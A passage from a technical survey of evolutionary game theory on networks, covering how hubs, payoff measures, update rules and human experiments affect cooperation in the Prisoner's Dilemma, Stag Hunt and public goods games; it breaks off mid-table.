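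*Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) shows this sequence in a simulation with T = 1.5 and S = 0. The last defecting hub kept defecting for about 16,000 rounds. After it switched to cooperation, the defectors around it soon did the same, and cooperation rose sharply across the network.

A defecting hub can survive if cooperators keep reappearing among its contacts. *Natural selection of cooperation and degree hierarchy in heterogeneous populations* (Gómez-Gardeñes, Poncela and colleagues, 2008) describes two hubs that share many contacts but are not linked to each other. One hub defects, while the other cooperates and has enough cooperating contacts of its own to stay successful. The shared contacts alternate indefinitely between copying one hub and copying the other, so the defecting hub always has someone to exploit.

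Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues also simulated 4,000 players with four contacts on average and S = 0. When T was below about 1.7, at least 90 per cent of the players ended up cooperating permanently. At higher T, players with few contacts began to switch between cooperating and defecting, and near T = 2.9 only the largest hubs still cooperated all the time.

### Hubs in all three games

Santos and colleagues compared their fully linked population of 10,000 players with networks of the same size, some more uneven than others, that averaged four contacts per player. Half the players cooperated at the start. Players added up their payoffs and changed strategy by the replicator rule.

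Two of the networks were scale-free and had the same degrees. Santos and colleagues grew one by adding players who preferred to link to those who already had many contacts. The oldest players became hubs, and many of them were linked to each other. They made the other network by randomly swapping the ends of the first one's links, which removed this pattern.

| Population | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Snowdrift |
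|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | defectors take over | cooperators lose if x* is above 50% | cooperators and defectors coexist |
| Moderately uneven | cooperators survive in some games | cooperators survive in some games with x* above 50% | defectors prevail only when T is high |
| Scale-free, links shuffled | cooperators survive in more games | cooperators and defectors coexist in some games with x* above 50% | cooperators dominate at every T |
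| Scale-free, as grown | cooperators withstand more fear | cooperators take over where they had only coexisted | defectors disappear |

Cooperation increased in all three games as degrees became more uneven. The results were similar for populations from 100 to 100,000, though small populations showed more random variation. Links between hubs increased cooperation further because a cooperating hub could then benefit from other cooperating hubs as well as from its less connected neighbors.

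The scale-free networks almost eliminated the effect of greed, but fear still strongly deterred cooperation. Santos and colleagues attribute the effect of fear to the many long-distance links, which keep cooperators from forming compact clusters and leave them exposed to defectors when S is below zero.

The payoff sums suggest another reason. T doesn't affect a cooperating hub's payoff. It raises only what a defecting hub earns, and those earnings disappear as the hub's contacts copy it and defect too. S lowers a cooperating hub's payoff at the start, when the hub most needs to be successful. If half of its 20 contacts defect, the hub earns 8 when S is −0.2 but only 2 when S is −0.8, which is less than a defector with two cooperating contacts can earn.

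A second set of simulations also suggests that fear harms cooperation more than greed does. In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, Ichinose and Sayama (2014) started with 5,000 defectors, so cooperators could appear only when players switched at random. With no fear and an average of eight contacts, cooperators could take over the hubs at fairly high values of T, though not above about 1.8. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where fear was as large as greed, cooperation survived only when both were about 0.1. Hubs can spread cooperation quickly, but when fear is high, cooperators may never take them over.

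### A Prisoner's Dilemma with a tipping point

If cooperators have to win the hubs before they can spread, the outcome should depend on how many cooperators there are, as it does in a Stag Hunt. *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012) tested this with a measure called the average gradient of selection. It shows whether cooperators on a network tend to increase or decrease at each share of cooperators in the population, as the replicator equation does for a well-mixed population.

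They calculated the gradient from simulations in which players followed the Fermi rule. At a given moment, a player i with k_i contacts will switch strategy with probability

(1/k_i) × Σ 1/(1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i)))

where the sum covers only the contacts who play the other strategy. Adding up these probabilities for all defectors and dividing by the size of the population gives the chance that the next change adds a cooperator. Doing the same for cooperators gives the chance that it removes one. The gradient at that moment is the first chance minus the second. Pinheiro and colleagues averaged it over all the moments when the population contained the same number of cooperators, using 20 million simulations on 1,000 networks of each type.

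Each network had 1,000 players with an average of four contacts each. The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = B and S = 1 − B, so greed and fear were both B − 1. In a well-mixed population, the gradient for this game is negative at every share of cooperators.

On a random network where everyone had exactly four contacts, the gradient was positive over a wide range. The share of cooperators tended to rise when it was below a certain level and fall when it was above it, so the population behaved as if it were playing Snowdrift. This stable level was lower when B was higher. A tipping point close to zero had little effect.

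Ohtsuki and Nowak's formula for pairwise comparison instead predicts that defectors take over completely. It assumes very weak selection, whereas Pinheiro and colleagues used β = 1, so their players responded fairly strongly to differences in payoff.

On scale-free networks, the tipping point rose to a substantial share of cooperators, and the stable mixture rose to nearly full cooperation. Below the tipping point, isolated cooperators rarely took over hubs, and they died out. Above it, cooperators held enough hubs to spread through most of the population. The population as a whole behaved as if it were in a Stag Hunt, even though each player was still playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with each contact.

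These networks can have a tipping point and a stable mixture at the same time. No two-person game in a well-mixed population can have both, because its replicator equation allows at most one mixed equilibrium. Pinheiro and colleagues therefore compare the networks to group games with a provision point, which can have both.

The effective game also changes during a run. When Pinheiro and colleagues scattered cooperators at random, the cooperators had no clusters at first and generally did badly. As players copied their contacts, cooperators became linked mostly to other cooperators, and on scale-free networks the tipping point fell.

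Two runs on scale-free networks with B = 1.25 and β = 0.1 both began with 50 per cent cooperators but ended differently. In one, enough cooperators survived the early decline for the tipping point to fall below their share, and they took over the population. In the other, their share stayed below the tipping point throughout, and everyone ended up defecting. Chance events early in each run decided the outcome. In a well-mixed Stag Hunt, by contrast, the tipping point is set by the payoffs and does not move during a run.

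When β is 0.1, selection can be weak among ordinary players and strong around hubs. A player who compares herself with a contact who earned 1 point more will copy that contact 52 per cent of the time, which is close to a coin toss. If the contact is a hub that earned 30 points more, she will copy it 95 per cent of the time.

The simulations used different settings. For example, Pinheiro and colleagues followed the equal-degree network over time with B = 1.01 and β = 10, so those runs can't be compared directly with the two scale-free ones. But they report that the contrast between coexistence and a tipping point also appeared under other update rules.

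The population behaves as if it were playing a Stag Hunt, but an individual player would still earn more by defecting after the population has passed the tipping point. Full cooperation therefore lasts only as long as players copy successful contacts instead of choosing their best replies.

### Networks where hubs do not help

Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, found the opposite about hubs. They compared a random network of equal degrees, a moderately uneven network and a scale-free network, each with 10,000 players. In all three of their games, cooperation was highest on the equal-degree network and lowest on the scale-free network. They agreed with Santos and colleagues, though, that networks generally support more cooperation than well-mixed populations.

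Iyer and Killingback's Prisoner's Dilemma is a donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c so that a partner gains b. They also used a Snowdrift game and a new game about two people rowing home in a double scull. If both row, they arrive in time for a party. If only one rows, they arrive too late for it, and if neither rows, they don't arrive at all. With ρ = c/b, the payoffs are R = 2 − ρ, T = 1/2, P = 0 and S = 1/2 − ρ. By this report's definition, the game is a Stag Hunt for any ρ between 1/2 and 3/2, and its tipping point in a well-mixed population is ρ − 1/2. Iyer and Killingback call it a Stag Hunt only when ρ is above 1, where not rowing is risk-dominant.

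To compare the games, they defined a cooperation index, the long-run share of cooperators averaged over all values of ρ that each game allows. It ranges from 0, when nobody cooperates at any ρ, to 1, when everyone cooperates at every ρ. The runs started with half the players cooperating, which affects the outcome of the rowing game.

In the donation game, cooperators took over if roughly

1/ρ > k − 1

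where k is the average number of contacts. This is the same as b/c > k − 1, slightly easier to satisfy than the rule b/c > k. In the rowing game, the condition for values of ρ above 1 was roughly

1/(ρ − 1) > k − 1

The last two columns of the table give the values of the index that follow from these conditions.

| Game | Range of ρ | Index if well mixed | Index with k = 4 | Index with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
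| Donation game | 0 to 1 | 0 | about 0.33 | about 0.14 |
| Snowdrift | 0 to 1 | 0.614 | no simple formula | no simple formula |
| Rowing game | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 | about 0.83 | about 0.64 |

In the rowing game, a well-mixed population that starts with half its members rowing reaches full cooperation only if the tipping point is below 50 per cent. If each member has only four contacts, a population with the same start reaches full cooperation even in games whose well-mixed tipping point is as high as 83 per cent.

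Iyer and Killingback found it surprising that two such different games had such similar conditions. The reasoning behind b/c > k offers an explanation. Under weak selection, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator among her k − 1 other contacts than a defector linked to her. If each of them plays one of those other contacts at random, the cooperator's expected benefit is higher by b/(k − 1) and her cost is higher by c, so she does better if b/c > k − 1. When half of a rowing population rows, the same calculation gives 1/(ρ − 1) > k − 1. This explanation is only rough because it leaves out the chance that the two play each other. In the donation game, including that chance would cancel the cooperator's extra benefit, as it does under birth-death updating.

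The conditions also worked reasonably well on four real networks. High-energy theorists who had written papers together had 5.3 contacts on average, and the networks that make up the Internet had 5.4. Both networks supported a good deal of cooperation in the donation game. A network of astrophysicists with 23 contacts each and a Facebook network with 48 supported very little.

### Total payoffs or payoffs per game

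The simulations give different results for hubs mainly because they measure success differently. Santos and colleagues added up a player's payoffs from all her contacts. Iyer and Killingback had each player play one randomly chosen contact before comparing payoffs. With their method, a hub's expected payoff is its average per game, so having 20 contacts instead of four is no advantage in itself.

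Iyer and Killingback argue that hubs hinder cooperation under this method. A hub's many contacts tend to include both cooperators and defectors, so a cooperating hub is poorly protected. Players with few contacts can form clusters more easily, so cooperation increased when they were linked mainly to each other.

Szolnoki and colleagues tested the effect of the payoff measure by moving gradually from total to average payoffs on the same scale-free networks, with S = 0. Cooperators dominated at every T between 1 and 2 with total payoffs, but with average payoffs they had almost died out once T was above 1.2, much as they do on networks where everyone has the same number of contacts. When total payoffs had only a small weight, cooperators still occupied most of the hubs, but they often lost them and couldn't reliably spread cooperation from them. Strategies spread mostly from hubs to players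 with fewer contacts under total payoffs, and in the opposite direction under fully averaged payoffs.

Averaging also changes the game that each player faces. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2014) shows this with a star, a network in which one hub is linked to everyone else and the others have no other links. Suppose the hub has 20 contacts. When the hub cooperates, it gives each contact b, and each of these contributions lowers its own average payoff by only c/20. When a contact cooperates, it bears the full cost c and raises the hub's average payoff by only b/20. Cooperation by a contact therefore provides much less benefit relative to its cost than cooperation by the hub. In the donation game with weak selection, Maciejewski and colleagues found that averaging entirely removed the star's ability to support cooperation.

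Ichinose and Sayama found that the gap between the two measures narrowed as they raised the average number of contacts from 4 to 16. In their simulations, which started without any cooperators, more contacts reduced cooperation when players compared total payoffs and increased it when they compared average payoffs.

Even with total payoffs, hubs have an advantage only if each extra contact is worth having. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda subtracted a fixed cost h from every payoff to represent the cost of keeping up a contact. This leaves greed and fear unchanged and makes no difference in a well-mixed population or on a network where everyone has the same number of contacts, but on a scale-free network it can determine who gets copied.

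With payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, T for defecting on a cooperator and 0 otherwise, hubs lost their lead in the simulations once the cost h reached 0.24. At h = 0.3, the scale-free network still supported more cooperation than one where all players had the same number of contacts, but only when T was at most 1.4. At h = 0.6 the limit fell to 1.1, and at h = 1 the advantage was gone. When h was 2 or more, players with few contacts lost the least and rarely changed strategy, so about half the population still cooperated after 5,000 rounds because half had cooperated at the start. Costs of 0.5 and 1 also removed the scale-free network's advantage in many Snowdrift games and Stag Hunts.

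Skyrms's Stag Hunt shows why. A stag-hunting hub with 20 contacts, half of whom hunt stag, earns 10 × 4 = 40. Players with four contacts can earn at most 16, so they tend to copy the hub. Subtracting 3 from every player's payoff per contact reduces the hub's total to −20, while hare hunters earn 0, so the hub is likely to copy one of them. Both versions have the same tipping point of 75 per cent in a well-mixed population. On an uneven network, the outcome also depends on whether an average contact brings a profit or a loss, so x* alone is not enough to describe the game.

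*Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) makes the same point about shifting payoffs, and finds much more cooperation with total than with average payoffs over part of the range. The right measure depends on the setting. Totals make sense for a company that can reinvest the profits from all its customers, but if each customer takes up costly staff time, the extra ones may add little. Averages are the better model where people judge a strategy by how well it works in a typical encounter.

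### People on uneven networks

All these results assume that players copy contacts who earn more. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the experiment with high-school students that counts somewhat against the rule b/c > k. The experiment was the largest of its kind at the time, with 1,229 participants aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. Of these, 625 played on a square grid with four contacts each, and 604 played on an uneven network where each had between 2 and 16.

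Mutual cooperation paid 7, defecting on a cooperator paid 10, and both other payoffs were 0. Each student made one choice per round, which applied to all their contacts. On the scale where R = 1, T was 1.43 and there was no fear, so based on simulations with total payoffs, we would expect high cooperation on the uneven network.

Cooperation followed almost the same course on both networks. It started at about 60 per cent, fell quickly to about 40 per cent and then more slowly to around 30 per cent, where it settled. On the uneven network, students with more contacts did not clearly cooperate more or less often, although there were too few hubs to rule out a relation.

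The students played 51 rounds with fixed contacts and another 59 in which their contacts changed every round. When contacts changed, cooperation was low from the start. Because the same students played both parts, experience may explain some of the difference in cooperation at the start of each part.

The students' choices did not depend on how much better or worse their contacts had done. What mattered was how many of their contacts had cooperated and what they had done themselves in the previous round. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had found the same pattern, known as moody conditional cooperation, in an earlier experiment on a grid. If a share c of her contacts cooperated in the last round, a typical moody player's chances of cooperating in the next are roughly

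after cooperating: 0.38 + 0.62c

after defecting: 0.15 − 0.10c

If 30 per cent of a player's contacts cooperated, she will cooperate 57 per cent of the time after cooperating herself, but only 12 per cent of the time after defecting. The formulas for these two probabilities do not include her contacts' payoffs, so a hub with a high payoff has no more influence on her than any other contact.

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, had used this behaviour to predict the result. They simulated 10,000 players, some of whom mostly cooperated, some mostly defected and the rest followed the moody rule. For any given mix of these types, cooperation was as common on a grid, a random network and a scale-free network as in a well-mixed population. With 5 per cent mostly cooperating, 59 per cent mostly defecting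 and the rest moody, their equation gives about 34 per cent cooperation, close to the students' level. The model did not predict the slow decline in cooperation during the experiment, which may have happened because some moody players became steady defectors.

The prediction makes the explanation more convincing than one devised after the results were known. But the experiment only partly tested the hub mechanism, because the students saw each contact's payoff per game and not the total, so a successful hub would not have looked unusually rich. Simulations with average payoffs also predict little benefit from hubs. However, they predict that cooperation will almost disappear at T = 1.43, and about 30 per cent of the students' choices were still cooperative.

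People at hubs might still influence others through their own decisions. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* describes an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The researchers first identified people with a strong preference for fair offers. When they placed these people at the hubs of an uneven network, the players around them made fairer offers. In the ultimatum game, a hub can reject one contact's unfair offer without affecting the others, whereas the students in Aragón had to treat all their contacts alike.

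## How stag hunting or hare hunting spreads from neighbour to neighbour

The students in Aragón responded to what their contacts did, not to what their contacts earned. Players who choose the best reply to their neighbours' actions do the same, so in the Stag Hunt either stag hunting or hare hunting can spread from one neighbour to the next.

### Best replies on a ring

Suppose hunters stand in a ring and each plays the Stag Hunt with the two people beside her. With Skyrms's payoffs (4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, 0 for hunting stag alone), hunting hare always gives her 2 × 3 = 6. Hunting stag gives her 8 if both neighbours hunt stag, 4 if one does and 0 if neither does, so stag is her best reply only if both neighbours hunt it.

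A block of stag hunters among hare hunters therefore shrinks from its edges. The hunter at each end has one stag-hunting neighbour, so she would get 4 from stag and 6 from hare, and she switches. The hare hunters just outside the block also have one stag-hunting neighbour each, so they keep hunting hare. If everyone revises their choice in every round, a block of seven shrinks to five, then three, then one, and then disappears.

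A single mistake can turn a whole ring of stag hunters into hare hunters. A hunter who switches to hare by accident will go back if she is the first to revise her choice, because both her neighbours still hunt stag. But if one of the neighbours revises first, he switches to hare too, because he now has a hare hunter on one side. Each of them then has a hare-hunting neighbour, so neither goes back. The stag hunters on either side of the pair switch next, and so on round the ring.

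Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant choice in the long run both on a ring and in a well-mixed population, but that the ring gets there far sooner. Suppose 100 stag hunters each make a mistake once in a thousand rounds. If they are well mixed, stag hunting ends only when 25 of them make a mistake at the same time, which takes more than 10⁵¹ rounds on average. On the ring, one mistake can be enough, and somebody makes one about every ten rounds. If each hunter has an even chance of revising their choice in any round, hare hunting then spreads to about one more hunter per round and covers the ring in about a hundred rounds.

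In a well-mixed population, the number of simultaneous mistakes needed to start the spread of hare hunting rises in proportion to the number of hunters. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) explains that on a ring where everyone has k neighbours on either side, k adjacent hare hunters are enough, however long the ring is. Ellison concluded that what large well-mixed populations do depends mostly on their history, whereas in small neighbourhoods it is more reasonable to expect the long-run prediction to come true. Skyrms concluded, more gloomily, that a social contract among neighbours can decay very quickly.

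The ring also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection that stag hunters might make fewer mistakes than hare hunters. Two adjacent hare hunters never switch to stag unless one of them makes a mistake, so stag can take over a ring of 100 hare hunters only if mistakes break up every such pair. That takes at least 50 mistakes, whereas one is enough for hare to take over a ring of stag hunters. If hare hunters make mistakes at rate ε and stag hunters at ε raised to a power, that power must be above 50 for stag to prevail in the long run, compared with about 3 in the well-mixed population of 100. Weidenholzer credits the general argument to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, who found that the pattern of mistakes hardly matters on a large enough ring.

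### How far a choice can spread

Few real networks are rings. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asked when a choice can spread by best replies from a finite group to an entire infinite network. The answer depends on what share of a player's contacts must make the choice before she does too. With Skyrms's payoffs, that share is 3/4 for stag and 1/4 for hare. A network's contagion threshold is the largest share a choice can require and still spread to everyone. The threshold is 1/2 on a line where players have two neighbours, 3/8 on a square grid where they have eight, and 1/4 on a grid where they have four.

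Morris proved that no network has a threshold above 1/2. The reason involves the number of links between players who have adopted a choice and players who haven't. If players adopt only when more than half of their contacts have, each new adopter has more links to earlier adopters than to everyone else. When she switches, her links to earlier adopters leave the count and her links to everyone else join it, so the count falls by at least one. A group that starts with 20 links to outsiders can therefore win over at most 20 of them. In Skyrms's Stag Hunt, then, a small group of stag hunters can't convert a very large population by best replies, whatever the network.

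The value of the hare determines which choice, if either, can spread. In the table, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a failed stag hunt is worth 0.

| Network | Contagion threshold | Hare can spread if it is worth more than | Stag can spread if a hare is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours each | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grid, eight neighbours each | 3/8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Grid, four neighbours each | 1/4 | 3 | 1 |
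| Line of five-person teams | 1/6 | 3.33 | 0.67 |

When the hare's value is exactly at one of these limits, the result depends on what players do when both choices give the same payoff. This happens with Skyrms's value for the hare on the grid with four neighbours, where a stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour gets 12 from either choice.

When the hare's value lies between the two limits, neither choice can spread to everyone, and both can persist. Morris explains this by the cohesion of groups, which is the smallest share of contacts that any member has inside the group. A group of stag hunters keeps hunting stag if every member has more than 3/4 of her contacts within it, while for a group of hare hunters a little over 1/4 is enough.

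In the last row of the table, each person has links to her four teammates and to one person in each of the two adjacent teams. With six contacts, hare gives her 18 under Skyrms's payoffs, so stag is better only if at least five contacts hunt stag. Suppose all the teams to the left hunt stag and all the teams to the right hunt hare. Members of the last stag team have five stag-hunting contacts and would get 20 from stag, so they keep hunting stag. Members of the first hare team have only one stag-hunting contact, so they keep hunting hare. Even a single hare team with stag teams on both sides would keep hunting hare. A single stag team between two hare teams would switch to hare, since its members have only four stag-hunting contacts and would get 16 from stag.

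Mistakes can still move the border between stag teams and hare teams. If one member of the last stag team switches to hare by mistake, her teammates are left with four stag-hunting contacts and switch as well. Converting the hare team on the other side to stag would take four mistakes at once, so hare still prevails in the long run, one team at a time. Something similar happens on a grid with four neighbours when hare is risk-dominant but worth less than 3. A square block of hare hunters stays the same size until a stag hunter beside it switches by mistake, and then others along that side follow. Weidenholzer reports Ellison's later proof that the average wait for hare to prevail on such a grid doesn't depend on the size of the population.

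### When hunters copy instead

Copying gives different results. Suppose each hunter on the ring with two neighbours copies the higher-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than she did. Every hare hunter earns 6. In a block of three stag hunters, the middle one earns 8 and the other two earn 4. A hunter at the end of the block keeps hunting stag, because the stag hunter on one side of her earned 8 and the hare hunter on the other earned only 6. The hare hunter next to the block keeps hunting hare, because her neighbours, a stag hunter with 4 and a hare hunter with 6, earned no more than she did.

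The block therefore survives but doesn't grow, and the same is true of any longer block. The hunter at each end would earn more by hunting hare, but she stays with stag because she copies a neighbour who has two stag-hunting neighbours, while she has only one. A block of two disappears because both hunters earn 4 and each copies a neighbour who earns 6 from hunting hare.

If everyone has three neighbours on each side, a block of stag hunters can also grow. Hare hunters earn 18, and the stag hunters in a block of six earn 12, 16, 20, 20, 16 and 12. The nearest hare hunter on either side has three stag hunters as neighbours, one of whom earned 20, so he switches to stag. The block gains one stag hunter at each end every round until everyone hunts stag. If the players chose their best replies instead, the four who earn 12 or 16 would switch to hare, and the other two would follow a round later.

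Weidenholzer and Carlos Alós-Ferrer found that the number of neighbours also affects which hunt prevails in the long run. When players copy others and rarely make mistakes, they end up hunting hare if each has two neighbours. With six neighbours each and Skyrms's payoffs, they end up hunting stag on any ring of more than 36 hunters. This is because six adjacent mistakes can start stag hunting, but ending it takes at least one mistake in every stretch of six hunters, which is more than six mistakes on a ring that large.

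Seeing the payoffs of players beyond one's own partners has a similar effect. On the ring with two neighbours, the hare hunter beside a block of three stag hunters could copy the middle one if he knew that hunter earned 8. The block would then grow instead of staying the same size. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer extended this result to networks in general.

Copying the highest earner can favour stag even without a network. Weidenholzer describes a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which the whole population pairs off at random each round. If two hare hunters switch to stag by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 4, more than anyone else, and everybody who revises copies them. Returning the population to hare would take simultaneous mistakes by at least half of it, because with fewer mistakes at least two stag hunters would still meet and earn the most.

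These differences explain much of the apparent conflict between network simulations, which often favour stag, and economic theory, which often favours hare. Many simulations start with a random half of the players hunting stag. On a ring of 1,000 players with six neighbours each, such a start will almost certainly include six stag hunters in a row, which is enough for everyone to end up hunting stag if players copy the highest earner. If they give their best replies instead, everyone ends up hunting hare, because three hare hunters in a row are enough for hare hunting to spread.

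Roca and colleagues found nearly full stag hunting on clustered grids in simulations that used copying. Buesser and Tomassini (2012) also used copying in *Evolution of Cooperation on Spatially Embedded Networks*, and found that grids encouraged cooperation in the Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Buskens and Snijders (2015) point out in *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games* that when Roca and colleagues used best reply instead, networks rarely increased cooperation.

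Simulations and the theory of rare mistakes also cover different periods. A simulation usually shows where a population settles from a given start, while the theory predicts where the population will spend most of its time if mistakes keep disturbing it. Their results can therefore differ for the same network and both be correct.

### The central huntsman

Skyrms adapts an example by Jackson and Watts to describe a network on which stag hunting does fairly well even under best reply. One person, the huntsman, hunts separately with each of the others, and they hunt only with him. Their best reply is always to do what he did last, as long as a hare is worth less than a share of a stag.

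The huntsman revises his choice much less often than the others. If everyone hunts hare and he switches to stag by mistake, the others follow in the next round. By the time he reconsiders, they are all hunting stag, so he has no reason to switch back. If he switches from stag to hare by mistake, the group follows him in the same way. Since he is equally likely to make either mistake, the group spends about half its time hunting stag and half hunting hare.

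This even split depends on the huntsman's patience. If he reconsiders while the others are still changing, he will stay with stag only if at least three quarters of them already hunt stag, but he will stay with hare even if as few as a quarter hunt hare. Skyrms notes that a less patient huntsman would spend less time hunting stag, though still a substantial share.

The split also depends on equal error rates. If the huntsman were twice as likely to experiment when hunting hare as when hunting stag, the group would hunt stag about two thirds of the time. In the well-mixed population, a factor of two was not enough to help stag hunters.

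### People on networks

Some experiments support Ellison's prediction for rings. In *Coordination and local interaction*, Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998) had people play a three-player coordination game either in fixed groups or with their neighbours around a circle. The fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while the players on the circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. Players in a fixed group have no partners outside it who might lead them to switch to hare.

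Other results fit less well. *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer with circles of eight people. The circles ended up hunting hare more often than well-mixed groups did, but many still reached stag. Copying explained choices on the circle better than best reply did.

*Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks* (Cassar, 2007) compared the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma on the same kinds of network. Groups of 18 people, with four contacts each on average, played for about 80 rounds. In the local networks, people were linked only to those near them on a ring. Small-world networks add a few long-distance links to this ring, so a person's contacts are still often linked to each other, but only a few steps separate any two people.

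In the Stag Hunt, groups tended towards stag on all three networks, most often on the small-world ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation was hard to reach on all three and lowest on the small-world ones. Cassar suggests that high clustering and short paths move a group towards equilibrium faster, which would help cooperation in the Stag Hunt and harm it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, Antonioni and colleagues point out that the differences in the Stag Hunt were small and came from only ten runs, and they doubt that the differences were statistically significant.

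These results may be mixed partly because networks matter only for some payoffs. Buskens and Snijders simulated Stag Hunts on 112,614 networks of 2 to 25 players, with payoffs that made hare risk-dominant. In some runs players chose their best reply, and in others they gradually became more inclined towards it. Most runs ended with everyone hunting hare. Stag did better on networks with more links, with a few well-connected players and without separate clusters, but only over a limited range of payoffs. Separate clusters also made it more likely that some players would keep hunting stag while others hunted hare.

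Antonioni and colleagues tested the effect of tight groups directly, with 80 students in sessions of 20. The payoffs were 5 for hunting stag together, 1 for hunting it alone, 4 for hunting hare beside a stag hunter and 3 for hunting hare together, so the tipping point was 2/3. Every student had five contacts. In the cliquish networks, the students were split into four groups of five, and each student was linked to everyone else in the group and to one person outside it. In the other networks, the links were random. The students in each session played on two networks of each kind, with 30 rounds on each network.

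A player with five contacts does best by hunting stag only if at least four of them do. In a group of five stag hunters who are all linked to one another, each member already has four such contacts, so outsiders' choices don't matter. On a random network where 85 per cent of players hunt stag, only about 83.5 per cent have four or more stag-hunting contacts, so the share begins to fall. Simulations started from 85 per cent, the average starting share in the laboratory, and assumed that players choose the best reply to their contacts. They predicted about 31 per cent fewer stag hunters on the random networks than on the cliquish ones.

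Among the students, however, stag hunting started out common and quickly spread to nearly everyone on both kinds of network, with no significant difference between them. Two of the eight cliquish networks did end up split, with some groups hunting stag and others hare.

The students saw only how many of their contacts had made each choice, so they couldn't have been copying successful neighbours. They became gradually more likely to hunt stag as more of their contacts did, without a sharp change at the tipping point, and they tended to repeat their last choice. Many therefore kept hunting stag when the best reply was hare. When Antonioni and colleagues simulated players who responded as the students had, the predicted difference between the networks disappeared.

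## Public goods on networks: overlapping groups and leaning on neighbours

A network shows who plays whom in a two-person game, but not which people contribute to the same pot in a public goods game. Most simulations form a group around each player, made up of that player and all her contacts. A player with k contacts then plays k + 1 games per round, one in her own group and one in each contact's group.

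### One round with overlapping groups

Suppose four players are linked in a line, Ada to Ben, Ben to Cleo, and Cleo to Dev. Ada and Ben contribute 1 in every game they play, while Cleo and Dev free-ride. Let r be 1.5, which is less than the size of the smallest group, so free-riding is the dominant choice in every game.

| Group (host first) | Stakes paid in | Pot after multiplying | Share for each member |
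|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ben, Ada, Cleo | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cleo, Ben, Dev | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Dev, Cleo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ada receives 2.5 and has paid 2, so she earns 0.5. Ben receives 3 but has paid 3 across three pots, so he earns nothing. Cleo earns 1.5 and Dev earns 0.5. If players copy contacts who earn more than they do, Ben may well copy Cleo.

Dev has no link to Ben, but his whole payoff comes from the stake Ben put into Cleo's pot. If Ben stops contributing, Dev earns nothing. In a pairwise game, Ben could affect Dev only by changing what Cleo does.

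On a square grid with four contacts each, a player shares groups with twelve others, only four of whom are her contacts. She shares two groups with each contact and two with each of the four players diagonally next to her, so a diagonal neighbour's contribution is worth as much to her as a contact's.

These shared groups make up for the grid's lack of clustering (triangles of contacts). In pairwise games, cooperators on a grid without triangles survive best when players sometimes copy someone who earns less, while those on a grid with many triangles survive best when players reliably copy whoever earns more. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, report that in the public goods game, reliable copying is best for cooperators on every grid compared, with or without triangles.

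Perc and colleagues also use a linear three-player game to argue that group games can't be reduced to pairwise ones. That claim is too strong for the linear game, which is equivalent to a set of two-person Prisoner's Dilemmas. But Hauert and McAvoy note that this equivalence is harder to apply on a network, where some members of a group may be unable to play in pairs. In the example, the equivalence would require Ben and Dev to play each other.

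### How much a grid helps

In a well-mixed population, contributors to a linear public good die out whenever r is below the group size N. On a grid, clusters of contributors can survive at a lower r, but the figures in Perc and colleagues' review imply that r must still exceed 60 per cent of N. In groups of five, the critical value is therefore between 3 and 5.

Even with large groups, a grid can still behave differently from a well-mixed population. In simulations with groups of 301, clusters of contributors could drive back free-riders even when r was very small. But as free-riders became rare, each of them shared pots with many contributors and earned a lot, so free-riding spread back into the clusters.

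A provision point changes the pattern again. In one set of simulations, each group had 25 members and r was 15. With a provision point of two, almost every group with contributors succeeded, so contributors had little to gain from being close together, and a moderate number survived among a majority of free-riders. With a provision point of 17, contributors in sparse areas lost their stakes and disappeared. A few areas had enough contributors to succeed, and contributing spread from there to almost the whole grid. Stag hunting spread in much the same way on the clustered grids.

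### One stake per game, or one stake for all games

A player with many contacts belongs to many groups, so it matters whether she contributes a full stake to each. In 2008, Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco compared a rule under which a contributor puts a fixed stake into every game with one under which she splits a single stake equally among all her games. Players then copied contacts with higher payoffs, following the replicator rule.

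Scale-free networks helped contributors under both rules, but much more when each contributor split one stake among their groups. Perc and colleagues report that contributors could then survive once r reached 30 per cent of the average group size, less than half of what they need on a grid. With four contacts on average, groups average five members, so this is an r of 1.5. Free-riding is still dominant in every group at that value, so the result doesn't come from small groups in which contributors get back more than they put in.

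A hub with 20 contacts who have no other links shows why splitting makes such a difference. The hub plays one game with all its contacts together and one with each contact alone, for a total of 21 games. The table gives the results for r = 1.5.

| | Full stake in each game | One stake split over all games |
|---|---|---|
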